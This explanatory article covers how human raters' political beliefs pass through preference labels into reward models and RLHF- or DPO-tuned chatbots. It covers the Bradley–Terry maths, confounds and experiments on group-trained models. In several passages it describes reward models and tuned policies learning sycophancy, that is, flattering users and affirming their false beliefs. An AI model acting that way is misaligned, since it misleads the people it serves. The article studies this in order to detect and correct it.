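# Detecting and correcting rater ideology in preference data for reward models

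## What preference data records and what rater ideology means

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce text by using huge collections of writing. They then tune the models on human judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

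If raters' political beliefs affect which responses they pick, those beliefs can also affect the reward model's scores and, through them, what a chatbot tells its users about taxes or immigration. Detecting this is hard because a political slant in the labels can have several causes, and many datasets leave out the information needed to tell them apart.

### From two answers to a tuned model

The best-known version of the recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on them. Raters then ranked answers that models had produced, four to nine at a time. About 40 contractors did this work. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, which is a record that a rater chose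 one of two answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 labels.

The labels train the reward model. In the last step, the language model, now called the "policy", generates answers to prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

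Developers still work this way. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models. Developers also reuse old labels indirectly, through existing reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for tuning a language model, uses no new human labels in its RLHF stage and takes all its scores from an existing open reward model. Any slant that reward model had picked up in training would have carried over into those scores.

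### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers and P for the probability that a rater chooses A. Then

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If three raters in four choose A, the odds are 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1 here. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the gap is 1.1, so A should get 75% of the choices. If the gap is zero, the choices should split evenly. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a choice can add up.

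The predicted choices depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would predict the same choices as any other pair with a gap of 1.1, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether both answers are good or both are bad.

Training uses the rule in reverse, adjusting the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the largest effect on how the scores are adjusted.

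Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the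 starting model. Because DPO uses the same preference labels, including whatever the raters put into them, correcting only a reward model does not correct a policy trained with DPO.

### What the record leaves out

A standard training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

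Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. The best-fitting reward gap is log(60/40), about 0.41, whether 60 raters would always choose A and 40 would always choose B out of conviction, or all 100 have only a faint preference for A. Once the labels are pooled without rater identities, these two populations produce the same reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the trained scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule which here means the average probability, across raters, that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking ignores how strongly raters feel. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off users, who would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot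 learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users a little but harms the poorer students a lot.

The make-up of the rater pool can decide which answers win on contested prompts, but outsiders can seldom reconstruct who the raters were. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) considered four datasets for comparing groups of raters, and two could not support the comparison. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from NVIDIA, contains combined scores with no rater identity. PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people judge the same answers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarization between groups of annotators, reports a similar shortage of usable data because researchers often release a single combined label per item or omit the annotators' social characteristics. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, so the data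 cannot show disagreement over those answers.

Some datasets do record information about their raters. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has labels from 3,603 people in five countries, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that it includes their political stances. MultiPref separates ordinary crowdworkers from screened experts. Jha took the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These groups are divided by expertise, not politics, but the result gives some idea of how much a label can depend on who gave it.

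### A definition

Rater ideology means a rater's stable political beliefs, in so far as they change which answers that rater prefers. A formula makes this exact. Give each answer a quality θ, its position on whatever the developers want to measure, such as helpfulness or accuracy. Give it also a slant z, how far it leans to one political side, with higher values further left. Each rater has an ideology weight γ, and

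log-odds of choosing A over B = (θ of A − θ of B) + γ × (z of A − z of B)

A rater with γ = 0 judges answers on quality alone. A rater with a positive γ favors left-leaning answers beyond their quality, and a rater with a negative γ favors right-leaning ones. Because γ describes a rater's choices rather than their private convictions, a party activist who always picks the better answer has γ = 0.

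Ideology in this sense must also be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. A rater whose answers vary like this has no ideology on the issue, even if each choice looks political.

### One tax question, six raters

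For example, a prompt might ask, "Should the government raise the top rate of income tax?" Answer A argues for the rise because it would pay for public services and reduce inequality. Answer B argues against it because it would discourage work and investment. The answers are equally accurate and clear. A has a slant of +1, and B has a slant of −1.

A rater with γ = 0.5 then has log-odds of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and chooses A 73% of the time, while a rater with γ = −0.5 chooses it 27% of the time. If A were also the better answer by 0.5 on the quality scale, a neutral rater would choose it 62% of the time. The right-leaning rater (γ = −0.5) would choose it 38% of the time, so even this modest ideological lean is enough to make a rater choose the worse answer more often than not.

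Other factors can tilt the labels. In a hypothetical example, six raters each judge 100 pairs like this one under each of three conditions: the user states no opinion, wants higher taxes, or wants lower taxes.

| What drives the rater | A chosen, no opinion | A chosen, user wants higher taxes | A chosen, user wants lower taxes | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning ideology (γ = 0.5) | 73 | 73 | 73 | Same tilt next month, and on other political topics |
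| Severity | 50 | 50 | 50 | Low marks for both answers, if the task asks for marks |
| Carelessness | 50 | 50 | 50 | Still near 50 when one answer is plainly worse |
| A temporary state | 50 early, 60 late | 50 early, 60 late | 50 early, 60 late | Tilt comes and goes with working conditions |
| A guideline that favours A | 90 | 90 | 90 | Raters of all politics agree until the rule changes |
| Rewarding agreement | 50 | 73 | 27 | Tilt follows the user |

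Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower than other raters do. It does not affect comparisons, because a harsh rater takes the same amount off both answers and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Severity does matter when raters give marks, as examiners do, and educational testing has its own models for it.

Carelessness usually pulls the fitted gap towards zero, and repeating a question can reveal it. But raters who are not obviously careless also contradict themselves surprisingly often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored an identical exchange of greetings three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ideology seems to have little to do with this inconsistency.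 In their analysis, demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency. Inconsistent raters can still skew scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

Ideological choices must be stable across repeat tests, but stability doesn't prove ideology, because two raters may also consistently apply different meanings of "helpful". One may take it to mean informative and the other practical. If answer B happens to include a worked example of a tax bill, the rater who values practicality will choose B today and again next month, for reasons unrelated to tax policy.

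A rater's state (tiredness, distress, attention) can change over hours or weeks. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They call a systematic and lasting change in the rater a "rater state shift", and they use "rater state confound" for cases where a label reflects that state rather than a stable judgment about the answers. They provide a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no measurements of raters, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, which are different jobs from preference rating.

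Their arithmetic applies to any push in one direction, including ideology, so it is useful whether or not the hypothesis is correct. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, and the state raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. The odds of A over B in an ideal policy then rise by a factor of exp(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 for β = 0.1. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce the shift, and it may not help much in estimating the shift either. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

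A company with rater-level records could check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Outsiders can only audit finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest doing this with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, to see whether validation concentrates on the distressing ones. Their planned pilot, on three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B, would show whether the measures work, but not whether rater strain caused any validation they find. Distinguishing a rater's state from ideology depends on rater-level records. Choices that drift within a session, or shift for many raters at once after a surge of distressing prompts, point to state.

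When raters follow written guidelines, their labels can look the same as labels based on political belief. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that discuss public services, and only A does. Nearly everyone picks A, including conservatives. The tilt comes from whoever wrote the guidelines, and a new set of raters would reproduce it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT's labels reflected their own preferences through the instructions they gave raters. Few people can check for this in other datasets because, as Lambert notes, labs normally don't release their instructions. He also considers it an open question whether raters follow the instructions or their own values. The Community Alignment raters were instead told to label by their individual opinion, so a rater in that dataset who favours A out of political belief has followed the instructions.

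Some raters also reward answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research suggesting that preference labels favour answers that affirm the user's stance, and that tuning can strengthen this tendency. On the tax question, such a rater chooses A when the user complains that the rich pay too little, and B when the user complains about the tax bill. If 80 of every 100 prompts come from users who want higher taxes, the rater in the last row of the table chooses A about 64% of the time overall, and an analyst who ignored the users' opinions would mistake this for a left-wing lean.

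### Measurement and removal

Whether anyone can measure rater ideology is a separate question from whether developers should remove it. Measuring it means estimating γ, which requires a record of who gave each label, enough labels from each rater, and a measure of each answer's slant that doesn't come from those raters' choices. Even then, comparing raters shows only how they differ, so a lean they all share can be mistaken for quality.

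Whether to remove rater ideology depends on why the developers asked raters, so the same choice of answer A, from a rater with the same γ, can be a defect in one project and a legitimate vote in another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then a political tilt is an error that the designers may overrule. Raters may instead supply evidence. Ideology distorts evidence about a fact, such as what a past tax rise did to revenue, but when the evidence is about what the public finds acceptable, the spread of political views is part of what the developers want to know. Or raters may hold authority, as a representative sample whose choices bind the developers, and correcting for their politics would then amount to discarding votes. Coyne observes that developers rarely make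 the role explicit.

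## How raters' beliefs pass into labels, reward models and policies

There is good evidence that raters' beliefs change their labels. It is less certain how much those beliefs then affect the reward model and the tuned policy. The mathematics is clear under ideal conditions, but the experiments are few and fairly small.

### Beliefs and labels

Some of the clearest evidence on labels comes from toxicity rating, in which people judge how offensive posts are so that a classifier can learn to flag them. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two such studies with raters in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used swear words without attacking any group, and five were ordinary posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among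 Black Americans. The raters also answered questions about their politics and specific beliefs, such as how harmful hate speech is.

Conservative raters gave the anti-Black posts lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.44, so political leaning accounts for about a fifth of the variation between raters. Conservatives found the posts with swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.17. They also tended to rate the posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was very weak (0.08) and not quite statistically significant.

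These raters were more lenient on one kind of post and stricter on another, as one would expect if their beliefs were affecting their judgments. A rater who was simply harsh would have marked down all three kinds.

Specific beliefs predicted the ratings better than political leaning did. Raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, correlated at −0.57 with their racism ratings of the anti-Black posts. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six raters per post, which is closer to how developers normally collect labels. Higher scores on the scale still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning no longer predicted them significantly. Conservatives did, however, rate the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. A developer who records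 only whether raters are liberal or conservative may therefore miss much of the effect of their beliefs.

Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. This is only weak evidence that the detector's scores reflect some raters' views more than others', because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and Sap and colleagues describe the analysis as a pilot.

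Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany judged a chatbot's answers, which is a different task from rating a stranger's post. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender. To get varied answers, the researchers used a model without safety filtering and gave it either no special instruction or one of four: to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. Raters said how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, emotionally aware (recognising the user's emotions) and sensitive (thoughtful, encouraging and open).

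Ali and colleagues analysed the ratings with a mixed ordinal regression. "Ordinal" means that the model treats "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" as ordered steps without assuming that the steps are equally large. Each characteristic of a rater, such as being conservative, shifts the log-odds of a higher rating by a fixed amount. "Mixed" means that every rater also gets a personal baseline, so that one habitually generous conservative doesn't count as five separate pieces of evidence about conservatives. The regression adjusts for country, gender, age and ethnicity. It gave these results for politics:

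| Dimension | Odds of a higher rating, conservatives relative to liberals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.50 |

An odds ratio of 1.27 is a modest difference. If a liberal has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is emotionally aware, a comparable conservative has a 56% chance. The evidence for this difference is also modest, because the five regressions contain 70 such estimates, for politics and the other characteristics, and a p-value of 0.01 could easily turn up among them by chance.

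Politics may still affect toxicity ratings despite the result in the last row, because the regression estimates one number for conservatives across all the answers. If conservatives found the "Republican voter" answers less toxic than liberals did, and the "focus on equality" answers more toxic, the two effects would cancel and the odds ratio would be near 1. Sap and colleagues found such a reversal between kinds of post. Testing for it here would require an interaction term between a rater's politics and an answer's style. Ali and colleagues could add one, since they know which instruction produced each answer.

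The first two rows show that conservatives were more generous on two dimensions, on average, across answers of every style. But generosity, like severity, cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so the regression doesn't estimate the ideology weight γ.

### From a divided pool to one reward gap

Suppose 70% of a pool's raters lean left and 30% lean right, and they compare two equally good answers to the tax question, one framed from the left and one from the right. The left-leaning raters choose the left-framed answer 80% of the time, and the right-leaning raters choose it 30% of the time. Over the whole pool, the left-framed answer wins

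0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

or 65% of the comparisons. The reward gap that reproduces this rate under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.65/0.35), which is 0.62.

The left-leaning raters' choices correspond to a gap of 1.39 in favor of the left-framed answer, and the right-leaning raters' choices to a gap of 0.85 against it. The reward model cannot represent both, so it fits the average of the choice probabilities. This gives a gap of 0.62, which no rater in the pool has. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write down the same averaging for raters in different temporary states.

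Combining labels by majority vote before training reduces random error, but it can also exaggerate the rater pool's lean. If the developer collects three labels for each pair from raters drawn at random and keeps only the majority verdict, the left-framed answer wins about 72% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.62 to 0.94.

The right-framed answer would need a quality advantage of about 0.79 for the pool to split evenly. A rater with no political lean would choose an answer with that advantage 69% of the time, so some right-framed answers that are clearly better would still lose in this pool.

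A reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, using features that predicted the raters' choices in training. If left-leaning framing predicted choices across many prompts, the model can score answers with that framing higher on new topics. If the framing often occurred alongside another feature, such as greater length or more statistics, the model may reward that feature instead. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine which feature the model will use.

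Raters' beliefs can also make a reward model sycophantic when raters write their own prompts. In some projects, raters chat with a model and then judge its answers. A left-leaning rater might complain that the rich pay too little tax, and a right-leaning rater that taxes are too high, and each might choose the answer that agrees with them. Both are following their own beliefs, but in the pooled data, agreement with the user best predicts their choices, so the reward model may learn to flatter users of every persuasion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* contains a similar conjecture, that reward models should become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompts and labels the answers. If that is right, a developer could test a reward model for a left or right lean, find none, and miss sycophancy that came from rater ideology.

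### How optimisation enlarges the gap

In the ideal tuned policy, the reward gap of 0.62 multiplies the odds of the left-framed answer by exp(0.62/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. That is the same as

(0.65/0.35)^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1, the tuned policy gives the left-framed answer 65% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. This rises to 78% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives the right-framed answer, even though raters chose it more than a third of the time.

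The starting point matters too:

| Left-framed answers before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 17% | 28% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 83% |

If the starting model rarely frames the issue from the left, weak optimisation changes little. Strong optimisation can still make a rare framing dominant.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

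*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the general condition for this kind of amplification. The paper is about answers that endorse a user's false belief, but its first theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including slant. Let g be 1 for a left-framed answer and 0 for any other. For a given prompt, the ideal policy's share of left-framed answers changes by

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / average of exp(r/β)

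where the covariance and the average are over the answers that the starting model would produce. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the penalty.) The covariance is positive if left-framed answers have higher values of exp(r/β), on average, than the other answers do. Tuning increases the share of left-framed answers exactly when that is true.

With weak optimisation, the lean grows if left-framed answers have a higher average reward than other answers. The paper then relates this reward to the labels, using the log-odds that raters prefer the left-framed answer when it is paired with one that isn't left-framed. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, left-framed answers have a higher average reward whenever the average of these log-odds over all such pairings is positive.

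Counting wins is not enough to check this. Suppose the left-framed answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the competing answer is outstanding. Raters then choose the left-framed answer in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce the share of left-framed answers.

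Average rewards can also be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose every left-framed answer has a reward of 0.62, while 98% of right-framed answers have a reward of 0 and 2% have a reward of 3. The left-framed average is then 0.62 and the right-framed average is 0.06. Starting from an even split, tuning at β = 1 raises the left-framed share to 57%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the few high-reward right-framed answers become much more likely, and the left-framed share falls to 28%. Anyone auditing a reward model for political lean should therefore check the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

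Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This method, known as best-of-N, depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Suppose left- and right-framed answers are equally good and equally common, but the reward model scores left-framed ones higher. Best-of-4 then returns a right-framed answer only when all four samples are right-framed, so it returns a left-framed one 94% of the time, whether the reward gap is 0.62 or 0.01. In practice, answers also differ in quality, so a gap of 0.01 would rarely decide the outcome.

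*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. The researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong belief. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. With best-of-N, choosing from more samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

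That supports the mechanism, though not for political slant, which the experiment did not measure. The same test would work with 64 left-framed and 64 right-framed answers to each political question. Real policies also differ from the ideal one, because reward models learn from limited data and training never fully reaches the ideal policy. The percentages in the table are thus a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

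### Classifiers trained on one party's labels

The most direct way to test whether raters' beliefs get into models is to train separate models on labels from different groups and compare them. Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) did this with classifiers in *Hope vs. Hate*. They collected 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, and gave each comment to one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent. The raters marked each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The researchers then trained one version of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on each group's labels and ran all three versions on 150,000 new comments.

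The table shows agreement between each pair of groups, and between the classifiers trained on their labels. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Pair | Agreement between raters | Agreement between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and Independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

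The classifiers reproduced the raters' pattern of disagreement, with the one trained on Republicans' labels differing most from the other two. The levels in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers labelled different comments from the raters, most of them irrelevant. One of the clearest disagreements was over a comment that likened transphobia to a fear of heights or spiders and said it was nothing to be ashamed of. The classifier trained on Republicans' labels marked it as positive towards LGBTQ+ people, and the other two marked it as negative.

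Two classifiers might differ this much even if they had learned from similar people, because training involves randomness and each classifier learned from a different set of individuals. One could check this by splitting the Democrats at random, training a classifier on each half, and measuring how well the two agree, but Pofcher and colleagues don't report such a check. The agreement of 0.67 between the Democrat and Independent classifiers is a partial substitute, since those two also learned from different people but agreed noticeably more with each other than either did with the Republican classifier.

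Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the Republican raters were less careful or less consistent. Their labels would then agree less with everyone else's, and so might the predictions of a classifier trained on them. Each comment had only one Republican rater, so nobody can check how well Republicans agreed among themselves. Examples like the phobia comment suggest that at least part of the difference comes from beliefs, but how large a part is uncertain.

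These classifiers sort comments into categories, whereas a reward model scores answers to a prompt. But developers usually build both by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on human judgments, so group differences that pass into the classifiers probably sometimes pass into reward models too.

### Policies trained on liberal or conservative ratings

Ali and colleagues tuned language models on each group's ratings. In their first experiment, they took equal numbers of emotional-awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives. They paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones, then used DPO to tune one copy of a model on the liberals' pairs and another on the conservatives'. They did this for seven open models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then judged each answer from the tuned models as emotionally aware or not.

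The liberal-trained models scored higher than the conservative-trained ones by a pooled 0.049 (p = 0.010), or about five more answers in every hundred that GPT-4o-mini judged to be emotionally aware. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 compared with no tuning, so the choice of raters made more than half as much difference as the tuning itself. The effect was specific to what the raters had judged, since the same liberal- and conservative-trained models did not differ significantly in toxicity.

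Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, but surprisingly, the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. Similarly, Black raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than white raters did, but the models trained on Black raters' feedback scored lower.

The two results need not match, because a group's overall generosity cancels out when two answers are compared. Suppose liberals give two answers average ratings of 2.5 and 3.5, and conservatives give the same answers 2.8 and 3.8. The conservatives are more generous, but both groups prefer the second answer, and DPO uses only the preference. The two ratings in most pairs probably came from different people, since each rater saw only five of the 1,761 answers, but the shared generosity still cancels as long as both people belong to the same group.

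This explains why generosity had no direct effect, but not why the liberal-trained models scored higher. The two groups may have ranked the answers differently because they had different ideas of what emotional awareness is. Each model would then have learned its own group's idea, and the scores would depend on which group's idea the judge shared. There is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini is closer to liberals. In their study of YouTube comments, Pofcher and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label the comments without any training on them, and it matched 60% of Democrats' labels, 59% of Independents' and 55% of Republicans'. But that was a different task, and less careful labelling by Republicans would produce the same pattern. Ali and colleagues validated their judge against two human experts and found 85% agreement, but they used only 50 answers, and agreement with two experts does not show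 that conservative raters would have agreed.

The conservatives' ratings may also have been noisier. Conservatives agreed with one another slightly less than liberals did, at least about toxicity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models learn less from noisy ratings, so the conservative-trained models might have improved less because of noise rather than political values. To separate these explanations, liberals and conservatives could judge the tuned models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each group preferred the model trained on its own side's ratings, the cause would be a difference in values. If both groups preferred the liberal-trained model, noise would be the likelier cause.

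Using seven models makes the result look more secure than it is, because all seven learned from the same liberal and conservative ratings. If those particular liberals happened to rate more informative answers, all seven comparisons would be off in the same direction, and the confidence interval would not reflect it. The groups were also fairly small. The 208 people who called themselves conservative or rather conservative supplied at most 1,040 ratings per dimension. Even with equal numbers of ratings, the two groups may differ in their shares of men and women, or of Germans and Americans. As with the classifiers, the best check would be to divide the raters at random many times, train models on each half, and see how often a difference of 0.049 appears by chance.

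The experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that a model can behave measurably differently depending on which group supplied about a thousand ratings. It does not show that the models trained on liberals' ratings expressed more left-wing views, because the two outcomes scored, emotional awareness and toxicity, do not measure political slant.

### Opinions from neutral conversations

In both of those experiments, raters judged content close to the politics of gender or sexuality. Raters' beliefs might also enter a model through choices about everyday topics, which would be more worrying because few people would think to look for them there. Writing style is somewhat correlated with ideology, so raters who prefer a certain style on neutral topics might push a model towards the opinions that go with it.

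One small experiment tested a version of this idea with nationality in place of politics. The researchers used PRISM, the dataset in which participants from many countries chat with models and score the replies. They kept only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), they collected about 600 pairs of replies, one with a high score and one with a low score. They used DPO to tune four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, one for each country.

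To test whether training on a country's choices also moved a model toward that country's opinions, the researchers compared each model's answers on international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model trained on American choices was 0.022 closer to American opinion than to the average of the other three countries. The British model was 0.021 closer to British opinion by the same measure. The Chilean and Mexican models were further from their own countries' opinions than from the others', by 0.033 and 0.016. The confidence intervals for all four differences included zero. Every model was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, whichever country's raters it was trained on, which suggests that the survey answers came mostly from the base model's original training.

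The tuning did leave slight traces in style. Three of 22 text features differed reliably between the American and British models. The American model's text had more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model's text contained more questions. These differences were so faint that a classifier correctly identified which of the two models had produced a text only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

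This null result is useful but narrow. It makes it unlikely that a few hundred neutral choices have a large effect on the opinions of a very small model. It is weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of labels that a developer might use on a much larger model, where a weak pattern in the labels is more likely to affect the model. Nationality is also a poor proxy for ideology, because each country's raters include people from the left and the right, whose preferences may largely cancel out. The experiment may also have been too noisy to detect a small effect. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did, which suggests that the training sets differed in quality in ways unrelated to national opinion. A stronger test would group raters by their politics, have both groups judge the same neutral answers, and use a model large enough to hold reasonably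 stable opinions.

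## Other sources of political lean in a reward model

A reward model can favour left-leaning answers even if its raters had no political lean. The lean can come from the language model it is built from, which was already trained on a large part of the internet. It can also come from the models that wrote the answer pairs, the guidelines for labelling those pairs, or the AI that labels them, if one is used.

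In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models, all trained on standard preference datasets, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This result alone doesn't show that the raters leaned left, because a reward model's political lean can have other sources.

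But the researchers then trained new reward models on true and false statements, with no political preferences involved. They used four datasets, covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia facts, and questions that models tend to answer falsely. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset. Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 cases.

Political content in the training data doesn't explain this lean. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed it before training. To check whether false statements and right-leaning statements happened to share wording, they also trained a simple model whose only input was short runs of words. It leaned the same way as the larger models on only one of the four datasets. They left the source of the lean open. It may already have been in Pythia, or it may come from some connection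 between truth and left-leaning statements.

### The pretrained base

A reward model starts out as a language model and is then trained on labeled pairs of responses. If few of those pairs differ in political slant, the labels hardly constrain how the reward model scores slant, and it may keep any lean the language model had already learned.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores of two groups of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern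 relationships.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just scoring familiar words highly. One developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference labels, and the Llama version's top answer was "Freedom" while the Gemma version's was "Love". The word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split.

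Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same labels and settings for both. With about 77,000 labels, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In other runs, more labels narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 were enough to offset it. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 labels still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

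These experiments tested moral vocabulary but not left-right political lean. The Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity with conservatives, so neither family is clearly further left. But the mechanism probably applies to politics too, and the raters cannot have caused the difference because the labels were identical.

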